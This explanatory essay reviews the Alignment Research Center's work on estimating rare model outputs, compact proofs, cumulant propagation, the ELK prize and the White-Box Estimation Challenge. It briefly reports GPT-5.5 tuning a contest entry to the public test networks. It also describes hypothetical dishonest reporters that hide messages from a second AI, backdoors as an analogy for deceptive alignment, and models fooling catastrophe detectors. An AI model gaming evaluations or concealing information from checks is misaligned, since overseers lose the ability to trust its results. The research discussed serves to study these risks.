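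The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which can estimate the target's probability without finding an input that produces it. The researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs and records how far the target's score falls below the highest score. If that gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, it must shrink by five standard deviations for the model to produce the target. Under a bell curve, that happens about three times in ten million. The weakness is that the estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a region where the researcher has no observations.

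Quadratic logit decomposition, the method nearest to ARC's theory, belongs to this second family. It applies the presumption of independence to a working language model by splitting the model's final internal activity into two parts, treating them as independent, and considering every pairing of a first part with a second. A thousand runs then yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the original runs did.

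*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* reports in its abstract that activation extrapolation did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Beating plain sampling is a modest achievement at such low probabilities, since a sample of ordinary size will usually contain no examples of the rare output and give an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless argue for developing new methods. Developers usually improve a model's worst behaviour through adversarial training, in which they find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. Training a model to lower an estimated probability of bad behaviour has much the same result if the estimate comes from searching for such inputs. A method that did not depend on search could in principle reduce a failure that nobody had managed to trigger. It would also help when conditions change,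 because a failure that is extremely rare in testing may be common in use.

The argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. No search would find the failure in a model that misbehaves only when given a long secret password, but small models trained on ordinary text are unlikely to contain such a failure. The conditions therefore favoured importance sampling. To show the advantage they expect, researchers would need models with failures that search cannot find but whose frequency is known, perhaps because the researchers built them in.

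Later researchers have worked on the same problem without using ARC's preferred solution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) again estimates how often a chosen token gets the highest score, over the same range of probabilities. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and measures each step among the inputs that passed the previous one. For example, six steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million. The paper also proposes a new way to score estimates, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditors' time. The ranking of methods depends partly on how heavily each error is weighted.

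In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper at another major conference in 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues study a risk that Wu and Hilton's set-up excludes. Deployed models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful answer once in many attempts. In Wu and Hilton's set-up, the model always chooses the top-scoring token.

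### Proofs as a test of understanding

In the third paper, Gross and colleagues used an explanation of a network to prove how accurate the network is. In 2024 ARC described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability (reverse engineering the algorithm a network has learned) with formal verification (proving that a system behaves as it should). Gross and colleagues attempted this combination in its strictest form. They credit Christiano with the project's initial support and thank ARC for "funding this project and making it possible at all".

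The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92 percent of the time. By inspecting one model, the researchers worked out how it found the largest number. An attention head, the component that determines which parts of the input to use, multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value. The head then copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number dominates. The other 150 models worked the same way.

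A proof here consists of a computation on the model's weights and an argument that the result cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model, and the number of inputs grows too quickly for the method to be feasible on a larger model.

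A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head. If the model is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Gross and colleagues also devised 100 still shorter proof strategies, which replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. With the two longer proofs, this makes 102 strategies.

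| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof, with a better way of bounding sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same without the better bound | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Further approximations to attention and to the path around it | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

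Going from the first proof to the second cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. Later steps save less work and lose more percentage points.

The third and fourth rows show how much understanding a model's structure can improve a proof that uses the same amount of computation. Suppose a model's score is the sum of two terms that depend on the same quantity. When the quantity is 1, the terms are 0 and 10, and when it is 2, they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each term separately concludes only that the sum is at least 0, because it uses 1 for the quantity in the first term and 2 in the second. Knowing which terms vary with the shared quantity lets the researchers group them and avoid much of this loss, which doubled the accuracy they could prove in the experiment.

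These results support using proofs to grade explanations. A vague or wrong account of the model would not have produced a short proof with a useful bound. Among strategies that treated the attention pattern as depending on a single direction, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for models where this was closer to the truth. The researchers wrote in their conference slides that "Proof length can be a metric on mech interp". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways to judge such explanations, says the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and names two follow-up papers.

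The most important finding for ARC is that the method broke down when it approximated several matrices that are multiplied together. Approximating each matrix by its main pattern leaves a small error. Gross and colleagues could not explain why these errors did not build up in the product, so the proof had to allow for the worst case. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial. They call this problem compounding structureless noise, and suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors stay small.

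For example, a hundred errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, could add up to 100, but if they are independent the total is typically about 10. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can rule it out, whereas a heuristic argument could presume independence and use 10. The paper suggests heuristic arguments as a remedy in its conclusion, and cites ARC's 2022 preprint on the presumption of independence. Its experiment supports ARC's view that proof is too strict a standard for explaining networks, but did not test whether heuristic arguments would do better.

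All of this work concerns a one-layer network performing a very simple task. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they left out common components of real transformers, could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from the proofs.

### What acceptance covers

Referees could assess whether the theorems in these papers follow from the definitions, how closely the estimates match the measured frequencies, and what bound a proof strategy gives for a given amount of computation. The papers also had to show what was new compared with earlier work, which an ARC blog post need not do. Acceptance suggests that competent outsiders found these narrower claims sound and interesting enough to publish.

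Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the referees endorsed the reasons for asking the questions. The ITCS proceedings list the backdoor paper under machine learning theory and cryptography, and its keywords are backdoors, machine learning, PAC learning and indistinguishability obfuscation. The abstract does not mention alignment. The comparison with deceptive models comes in the discussion after the theorems, and a referee who thought it far-fetched could still have recommended the paper. ARC announced the same work on LessWrong as *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

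ITCS does not publish its referees' reports. NeurIPS and ICLR post reports on accepted papers on the public website OpenReview, so outsiders can see what reviewers asked for instead of relying on the conference's name. Changes between versions of a paper can also be informative. The abstract of an earlier workshop version of the compact proofs paper describes 151 models, while the NeurIPS abstract adds tests with four input lengths. Referees often request such extensions, though researchers also make them unprompted.

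The rare-outputs paper passed peer review with a fair comparison that ARC's own approach lost. The result is useful, and publishing it speaks well of ARC's honesty, but it weakens the case for that method. A donor who read only the list of accepted papers would have concluded the opposite, so donors should not simply count acceptances as progress on the agenda.

The three papers also barely address the agenda's central assumptions. None defines a heuristic explanation, shows that a large trained network's behaviour has one, or measures how hard it would be to find. All three date from 2024, before ARC settled on its present goal of outperforming sampling. The results relevant to that goal are in the May 2026 preprint.

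## Measured results: estimating a network's output better than sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that understanding a network will make it possible to estimate very small probabilities from relatively few samples. In Neyman's example, an event requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, but someone who understood the network could estimate it from about three million samples. Neyman used the example on ARC's blog in November 2025 to motivate a training scheme. Developers would build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. They would train the model to cause fewer catastrophes while searching for the kinds of input on which it causes them most often. A clever model might learn to fool the detector, a problem Neyman mostly set aside. The scheme would also need a good estimate of the catastrophe rate throughout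 training, which random sampling cannot provide when catastrophes are rare.

ARC had worked on such estimates since 2022, but Neyman wrote that it previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress or deciding whether a method was good enough. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the team moved to simpler networks with random weights after the 2024 experiments on language models.

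It also used sampling as its benchmark. Sampling works on any network, and its accuracy is predictable. With N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the network's output divided by N.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that analysing a network can always do at least this well. Let M be a network with weights θ and let x be a random input. Write ε² for 1/N, so that a smaller ε stands for more samples. According to the matching sampling principle, every type of network has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, such that for every ε the estimator meets three requirements:

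1. It runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time it takes to run the network once and O means "at most, up to a constant factor".
2. Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)].
3. It is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

G can use about as much computing time as 1/ε² samples would take, and must be at least as accurate as that many samples typically are. If a network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so 10,000 samples typically miss the true average by about 0.005, and G's error must be no larger than that.

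The explanation π is a string of text or numbers about as long as the list of weights. Nothing so far stops it from simply containing the answer, so Neyman amended the statement. He split the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, and required G to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen context:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

A context of 100 bits can take about 10³⁰ values. An explanation of reasonable length couldn't list the answer for each of them, so it has to convey something about how the network works.

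Neyman gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the difference arises because some gates share inputs, the explanation π could point this out, and G could correct its estimate without running the circuit. Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to output 1 in 49 percent of the 1,024 possible cases, with no deeper explanation. In that case, π would only need to specify which bits matter, and G could run all 1,024 cases to get the exact average in about a tenth of the time sampling takes.

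If G had time to run only 512 of those cases, it would assume the rest split evenly, which is only a little better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only that G can match sampling in general, but it expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to explain.

The conjecture is still bold. ARC's researchers acknowledge in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would imply someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game.

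The conjecture only guarantees that an explanation exists, and a developer would also have to find it. Neyman therefore gave another version in which a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as the training, the total computation would double, which he considers a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

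### A word without a definition

The conjecture depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC still cannot define formally. Without that requirement, sampling itself would meet the other two requirements on average, so the principle would be true but useless.

Neyman says that, as a rule of thumb, a mechanistic method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, though he adds that this isn't entirely correct. In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer rules out generalising from the observed behaviour of the model, any of its components, or anything computed from them. His rule allows an estimator to examine randomly chosen cases, as long as it doesn't generalise from them to the others.

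A formal definition would therefore have to distinguish programs by the assumptions behind them, even though programs based on different assumptions can do nearly identical arithmetic. In Winer's example about prime factors, the two estimators differ only in the number they divide by.

This gap already affects ARC's results. For two of the functions tested in the May 2026 paper, the algorithm needs an average that has no simple formula, so it evaluates the function at 100 fixed points and takes a weighted sum. ARC's researchers concede in a footnote that this is arguably not mechanistic and leave it to future work. It does little harm there because a smooth function of one variable won't behave unexpectedly between those points, but a component of a deceptive model might do so in many places.

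### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

The paper concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer has n neurons, where n is the network's width. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. The main experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

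The weights are random too, but the algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. Most earlier theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over all possible networks.

Cumulant propagation passes a statistical summary from layer to layer of the network, without running any inputs through it. The summary consists of cumulants, which are statistics arranged by order. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, and they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

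Take a network of width 256 and track only the first two orders:

1. The inputs have averages of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. The squares of a first-layer neuron's weights add up to about 2, so its total has an average of 0 and a variance of about 2. Any two neurons use the same inputs, which makes them slightly correlated, with a typical covariance of about 0.12 in one direction or the other.
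3. ReLU turns the negative totals into zeros. For a bell curve with a variance of 2, this raises the average to 0.56 and reduces the variance to 0.68. The covariance between two neurons falls to about a quarter of its value, from 0.12 to 0.03.
4. The algorithm combines these numbers using the next layer's weights, applies ReLU again, and continues to the last layer, where it returns the averages.

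After ReLU, a first-layer neuron's output is zero half the time, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. But each neuron in the next layer adds up 256 such outputs, and the distribution of a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to a bell curve, and gets closer as the network gets wider. To capture the remaining difference, the algorithm can track cumulants from the third order up to some maximum order K. Its average squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

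The third step divides a covariance by four, which keeps only the first term of an infinite series. For two different neurons, the next term is only about 0.0006, so omitting it hardly matters. But a variance is a neuron's covariance with itself, and dividing it by four would give 0.5 instead of 0.68, an error that would be just as large in a wider network. The algorithm therefore separately calculates terms in which a neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarises part of the next order.

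When ARC's researchers tested a version without these two corrections, its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC's post announcing the paper, ARC had the general method in 2022 but found these details only because it had set out to beat sampling. A method can score well on this benchmark, which measures average error, and still have some old faults, such as sometimes giving a negative estimate for the average of a square.

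Fischer and colleagues had already applied the version that stops at covariances to small networks in 2022, and Wright and colleagues derived formulas for it in 2024. ARC added the higher-order cumulants, an analysis of how the error shrinks, and a more compact way to store the cumulants. Compact storage is important because the number of cumulants grows very quickly with their order. At width 256 there are about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. From the third order up, the compressed representation reduces the resources needed by a factor of about n, the network's width, without changing the answer.

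### What ARC proved and measured

The main theorem shows that, for a network of width n, ARC's best algorithm reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². Ignoring constant factors, 65,536 sampling runs at width 256 take about 4.3 billion operations, and the algorithm reaches the same accuracy in about 17 million.

The theorem holds for networks with a fixed number of layers as the width grows, and only when the required squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller. For looser requirements, ARC proved only that its algorithm matches sampling. The proof also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial, so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks in the main experiments. ARC believes it could extend the proof with more work.

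ARC's researchers varied the networks' width from 4 to 256 and the number of hidden layers (those between input and output) from 2 to 12, using five random networks for each setting. They treated the average of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples as the true answer. To compare how much computation the methods used, they counted arithmetic operations.

The best versions beat sampling on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. Some of this advantage might have come from comparing against a crude form of sampling, so the researchers also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to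 10.

They also tested rare events by making neurons in the last hidden layer output 1 when their total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Sampling was given 5,695 runs, which took about as many operations as the algorithm. Sampling did worse than always guessing zero once the probability fell below one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it remained the best method tested down to almost one in 57 million. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero, so the measured advantage ends at probabilities far larger than 10⁻¹⁸. The comparison left out importance sampling, the search-based approach that performed best in Wu and Hilton's language-model experiments.

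### Depth, time and counting

The algorithm's advantage shrinks in deeper networks. At eight hidden layers, it does worse than sampling when it tracks fourth-order cumulants. ARC conjectures that the algorithm's squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and ARC's measurements roughly agree. By that estimate, going from four layers to eight with K = 4 multiplies the squared error by 16 and the number of operations by nearly 4. Sampling's relative error stays the same, and its operations double. The algorithm's advantage therefore falls about thirtyfold, which is enough to eliminate most of its lead at four layers.

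The method would beat sampling again in a wider network, but ARC doesn't know how to match sampling when depth keeps growing or the network is narrow. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

The algorithm also does better when measured by operation count than by running time. On actual hardware, it still beats sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often loses in deeper ones, mainly because the code runs a small share of the operations very inefficiently. ARC made no serious attempt to fix this. Its researchers also left duplicate values out of the count, although the released code computes them. For example, the covariance of A and B equals that of B and A, and higher-order cumulants have many more such duplicates. For the step that applies a layer's weights to fourth-order cumulants, leaving out duplicates removes about five sixths of the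 operations in the basic version. The adjusted count is a fair forecast of what a well-written program could do, though nobody has written one yet.

Readers can check these measurements because the code is public, but few people outside the field could check the proofs, which fill much of a technical supplement of more than thirty pages. A revised version of the paper includes thanks to anonymous reviewers without naming a journal or conference, so at least some referees have read it. ARC has also opened the algorithms to competition through a contest called the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

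### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC first tried to match sampling on a problem about half-spaces, before it worked on random networks. A plane through the centre of a sphere divides it in half. Given several random planes and a chosen side of each, the problem is to estimate what fraction of the sphere lies on the chosen side of all of them. In a space with many dimensions, this fraction is the chance that every neuron in a one-layer network is active.

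If the planes were independent, two of them would leave a quarter of the sphere. But if the directions they face have a correlation of 0.1, they leave 26.6 percent. With many planes, such corrections interact. ARC's method multiplies in one plane at a time and, after each step, replaces the result with the best polynomial approximation of low degree to limit the size of the calculation. The degree depends on the computing budget. In 100 dimensions, with enough computing time for a million samples, the degree is 3.

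ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends this approach to other averages of a product of simple random functions, such as the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle and the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. ARC reports that the method roughly matches or beats sampling on half-spaces and logic puzzles, apart from factors that grow slowly with problem size. It is further behind sampling on permanents.

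In 2025 Neyman had listed permanents among the solved problems, but that was for tables whose entries are 1 or −1. ARC has since found that matching sampling on those tables is trivial, because the terms in the sum are uncorrelated. ARC released these results as working notes and warned that it might not write them up as a paper for some time.

### Trained models with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models that are far smaller than the random networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers, all of which are weights in the models ARC describes). ARC has spent the most time on a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Explaining such a model, in ARC's sense, means deducing its accuracy from its weights.

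| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Fully explained, in ARC's view |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained; the estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly described; no estimate that matches sampling |

The smallest model has to pick the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions in which the model follows a simple formula, then checked its answer in each. The model makes mistakes only where the two numbers are almost equal, because two coefficients that should be identical differ by about one part in 2,048. From this they calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

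The 432-weight model has far too many regions to check each one. Its 16 neurons read the sequence one number at a time. The researchers worked out that one neuron roughly stores the largest positive number so far, not counting the latest, and that another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more compute similar maximums, two of which leave out one of the recent numbers. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The researchers extended this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, more often than the trained one.

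But most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and the researchers could not match most of the trained model's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. They also did not account for the errors in their approximations. They learned a good deal about how the model works but could not deduce its 95.3 percent accuracy. Running the model on 10,000 random sequences would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and an ordinary laptop could do that very quickly. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this model "a major research breakthrough".

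The random network with four hidden layers and a width of 256 has about 330,000 weights, so size alone cannot be the obstacle. Unlike that network, the AlgZoo model is trained and reuses the same weights at every step of the sequence. Neyman expects reused weights to make estimation much harder even when they are random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from training.

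ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-weight model. Someone could guess the model's 95.3 percent accuracy by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error of the estimates over many altered copies.

### From random networks to trained ones

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their higher-order cumulants are small enough to ignore, but training can make these cumulants large. Suppose X and Y are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three variables are independent, so an algorithm that tracks only averages and covariances would estimate the average of XYZ as 0, even though XYZ is always 1. A trained network could depend on a similar relationship among many more neurons.

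ARC hopes that the explanation string will specify which higher-order cumulants the estimator should track, with an update after every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like an ordinary random draw. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might first transform its weights by a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. The explanation might then have to describe the result of that calculation instead of the weights.

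ARC's results on random networks and random products don't test this part of the principle, because random weights have no structure to point out and so the explanation is empty. In 2025 Neyman reported substantial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. The explanation would contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC still had to find an efficient way to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients, and it had not published a complete solution by October 2026.

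ARC has tried using its estimates to train a network, but only on a very small scale, with a student network of width 8 learning to imitate a random teacher of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar number of operations per step. ARC's researchers suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random. Errors may also have accumulated, because a mechanistic estimate can be off in the same direction at every step, while sampling errors tend to cancel.

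Real models also receive inputs that follow no known formula, such as questions from the public. Winer would accept sampling these inputs, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework. He reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so.

Comparing an algorithm with sampling is a good test of the algorithm but a weaker test of the principle behind it. If an estimator loses to sampling, ARC can conclude that the estimator's explanation was incomplete, which Neyman says is the only way an estimator could lose, so no single failure would refute the principle. Success on random networks also wouldn't establish that the principle holds for trained ones. If an algorithm matched sampling on the 432-weight model and on others trained in the same way, that would be the first evidence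 for the principle from a trained network too complex to work through by hand.

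## Prize contests as tests of ideas

ARC has twice offered outsiders large sums to work on its problems. In early 2022 it paid for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, and its own researchers judged the entries. In 2023 it offered a smaller prize for two algorithmic problems, which it closed without a complete solution. In 2026 it is paying for better estimates of a random network's average output, and a program does most of the scoring.

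### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The rules of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) ELK contest followed the builder-and-breaker game from its report. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had published so far. The strategy did not have to solve the problem, and it earned at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new assumption about the world to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. When several people sent similar ideas, ARC could post a counterexample, which later entries also had to survive.

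In the first round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and paid eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, about two and a half times what its theory programme had cost in 2021. Nobody won $50,000. ARC said that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

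ARC's list of credits has 29 names or teams under six strategies. Sixteen of them proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal calculations from the reporter's answers. The direct translator would be more useful because its answers contain information about those calculations, while the human simulator's mostly repeat what the footage shows. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could hide information in its wording, so that "yes" and "yes, it is" meant different things to the second AI. It thought this objection too easy and gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed because of it.

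Better entries allowed the reporter only short answers and checked them for consistency. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its message in facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC still awarded these entries prizes because this counterexample required a further pessimistic assumption.

Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change sharply when the world barely changes. Suppose a robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, and so on, until the tenth attempt fits between two frames. The direct translator gives almost identical answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then safe. But a developer has to use the predictor's internal state to measure how much the world has changed, and that state might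 consist of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the text but describes a very different world, so the direct translator would be penalised for correctly changing its answer.

Three entries proposed training a series of slightly stronger predictors and adapting each reporter from the previous one. If the first reporter was honest, keeping it honest might require a smaller change than making it simulate a human. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope for real systems. In ARC's counterexample, a predictor starts using a second, unrelated forecasting method. An honest reporter then needs a new translator for that method, and adding a human simulator may be simpler.

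ARC was less confident about its counterexample to proposals that compress the predictor's state and discard whatever would reveal what a person will believe. It admitted that the counterexample might need too much computation to be possible.

A prize meant that a strategy needed a new counterexample to defeat it, not that the strategy worked. ARC's researchers invented the counterexamples, decided which were plausible, and awarded the money. They acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. ARC could also sort about 90 percent of the proposals into fewer than twenty families of similar ideas, so the contest is weaker evidence that the problem is hard than 197 independent failures would be.

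ARC also wanted to teach people its way of working, and said it was not trying to reward only ideas new to it. Not all the entrants were newcomers. Those ARC credited include Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, who had already commented on the report, as well as Jacob Hilton and Beth Barnes, who both later took senior posts at ARC.

### A contest that a program can score

The White-Box Estimation Challenge uses the problem from a May 2026 preprint by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An entrant writes a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. ARC runs the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its earlier prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda".

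| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the three best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic contribution | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In every phase, the budget is enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 random inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the reference answers come from about 15,000 times as many runs, or around a billion.

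An entry's score on one network is

MSE × max(½, C/B),

where MSE is the average squared error of its estimates, C is the number of operations it used, and B is the budget. An entry with an error of 400 billionths that uses three quarters of its budget scores 300 billionths. Using less than half the budget earns no further discount. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros. The overall score is the average over many networks, and lower is better.

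Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encourages them to use language models as much as they like. Entrants do not have to understand the code a model writes, but they must disclose its use. ARC wants to find out how far models can advance its research when given a clear number to improve.

The entrant andrei_bulzan published an 82-page report, *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*. *A technique census of Phase 1* says this entrant never touched a line of code in an editor during the contest. The census also describes a case in which GPT-5.5 tuned an entry to the public test networks and a second model caught the tuning during an audit.

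### Sampling led in Phase 1

AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks when it launched the next phase, and had not named winners. The available scores come from 50 public networks and may change, because those networks may be unusually easy. One entrant calculated that a random draw would produce a set this easy only about once in 500 tries.

| Entry | Method | Public score, in billionths |
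|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 18 |
| Team Puffi | Evenly spread inputs, corrected using the weights | 91 |
| kaileh57 | Evenly spread inputs | 97 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread inputs | 155 |
| AIcrowd's comparison | Plain sampling | 647 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Formulas only | 1,653 |

In a write-up of the fourth entry, skye_nygaard (2026) reported that it beat plain sampling by a factor of 4.2. The leading entry's error is 18 times lower than plain sampling's. Its score is 35 times lower because the discount for using half the budget roughly halves its score.

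The best-documented entries still run the network and average the results, but they choose their inputs carefully. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every output. An entrant can therefore average over directions only, then multiply by the average length of an input, which is known exactly. Four teams used the same 66,048 directions, arranged in 129 sets. Each set contains 256 mutually perpendicular directions and their opposites, and any two directions from different sets are about 86 or 94 degrees apart.

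The entrant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, no fixed list of that many directions can do more than about 0.02 percent better than this arrangement unless it gives some directions negative weight. The leading entry's error is about a fifth of these teams', so it probably uses a different method.

One possibility is to weight the 129 sets differently for each network. Andrei_bulzan chose such weights by looking at the right answers, and the weights removed about 82 percent of the error, even on outputs not used to choose them. But the best correction Andrei_bulzan found without the right answers removed only about 1 percent.

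Mechanistic methods did worse on their own. In the census, the gain from ARC's third-order version of cumulant propagation falls from a factor of 46 in four-layer networks to 1.3 in 32-layer networks. Simpler formulas that track only averages and covariances could not reduce the error below about 860 billionths, which is worse than plain sampling.

The formulas were more useful for correcting a sample. Team Puffi calculated what the averages should be at the ninth layer, compared them with the averages in its sample, and used the difference to adjust the final estimate. This reduced the error by 17.6 percent.

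The same team's formula-only entry scored poorly but may be more useful to ARC. It approximates the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns at each layer instead of storing them all. On 30 test networks, its error was 77 percent lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48 percent lower than that of the fourth-order method, and it used a small fraction of the computation the fourth-order method needs. Its error was still almost eight times that of the method using evenly spread inputs.

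Another entrant, trim_qewas, measured how much formulas could improve if they used the true values of the quantities they track at every layer, which no real entry could do within the budget. The score was 55 billionths with exact averages and covariances, and about 8 billionths when each neuron's third- and fourth-order statistics were also exact.

In an account of the contest, jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311 on the public board, took these results to mean that even perfect formulas would lose Phase 1. But trim_qewas had compared them with a board that included scores AIcrowd later removed. Against the present board, 55 would beat every documented entry and 8 would beat the leader. The obstacle is therefore calculating these quantities accurately enough, which nobody has shown how to do in 32 layers.

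When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best possible algorithms for this problem to avoid sampling entirely. The Phase 1 results do not support that expectation, though a few weeks of competition cannot show what the best possible algorithm is. ARC has kept its view, and in July its researchers said that cumulant propagation would probably beat evenly spread inputs in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026).

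### Why the leading methods are the least known

An entrant called amalgonim scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. Those submissions represent fewer than 864 methods, because a team could submit 50 times a day and one entrant made 332 submissions. But jamesrahenry counted only about twenty participants who had published their findings, and the leading entrant was not among them.

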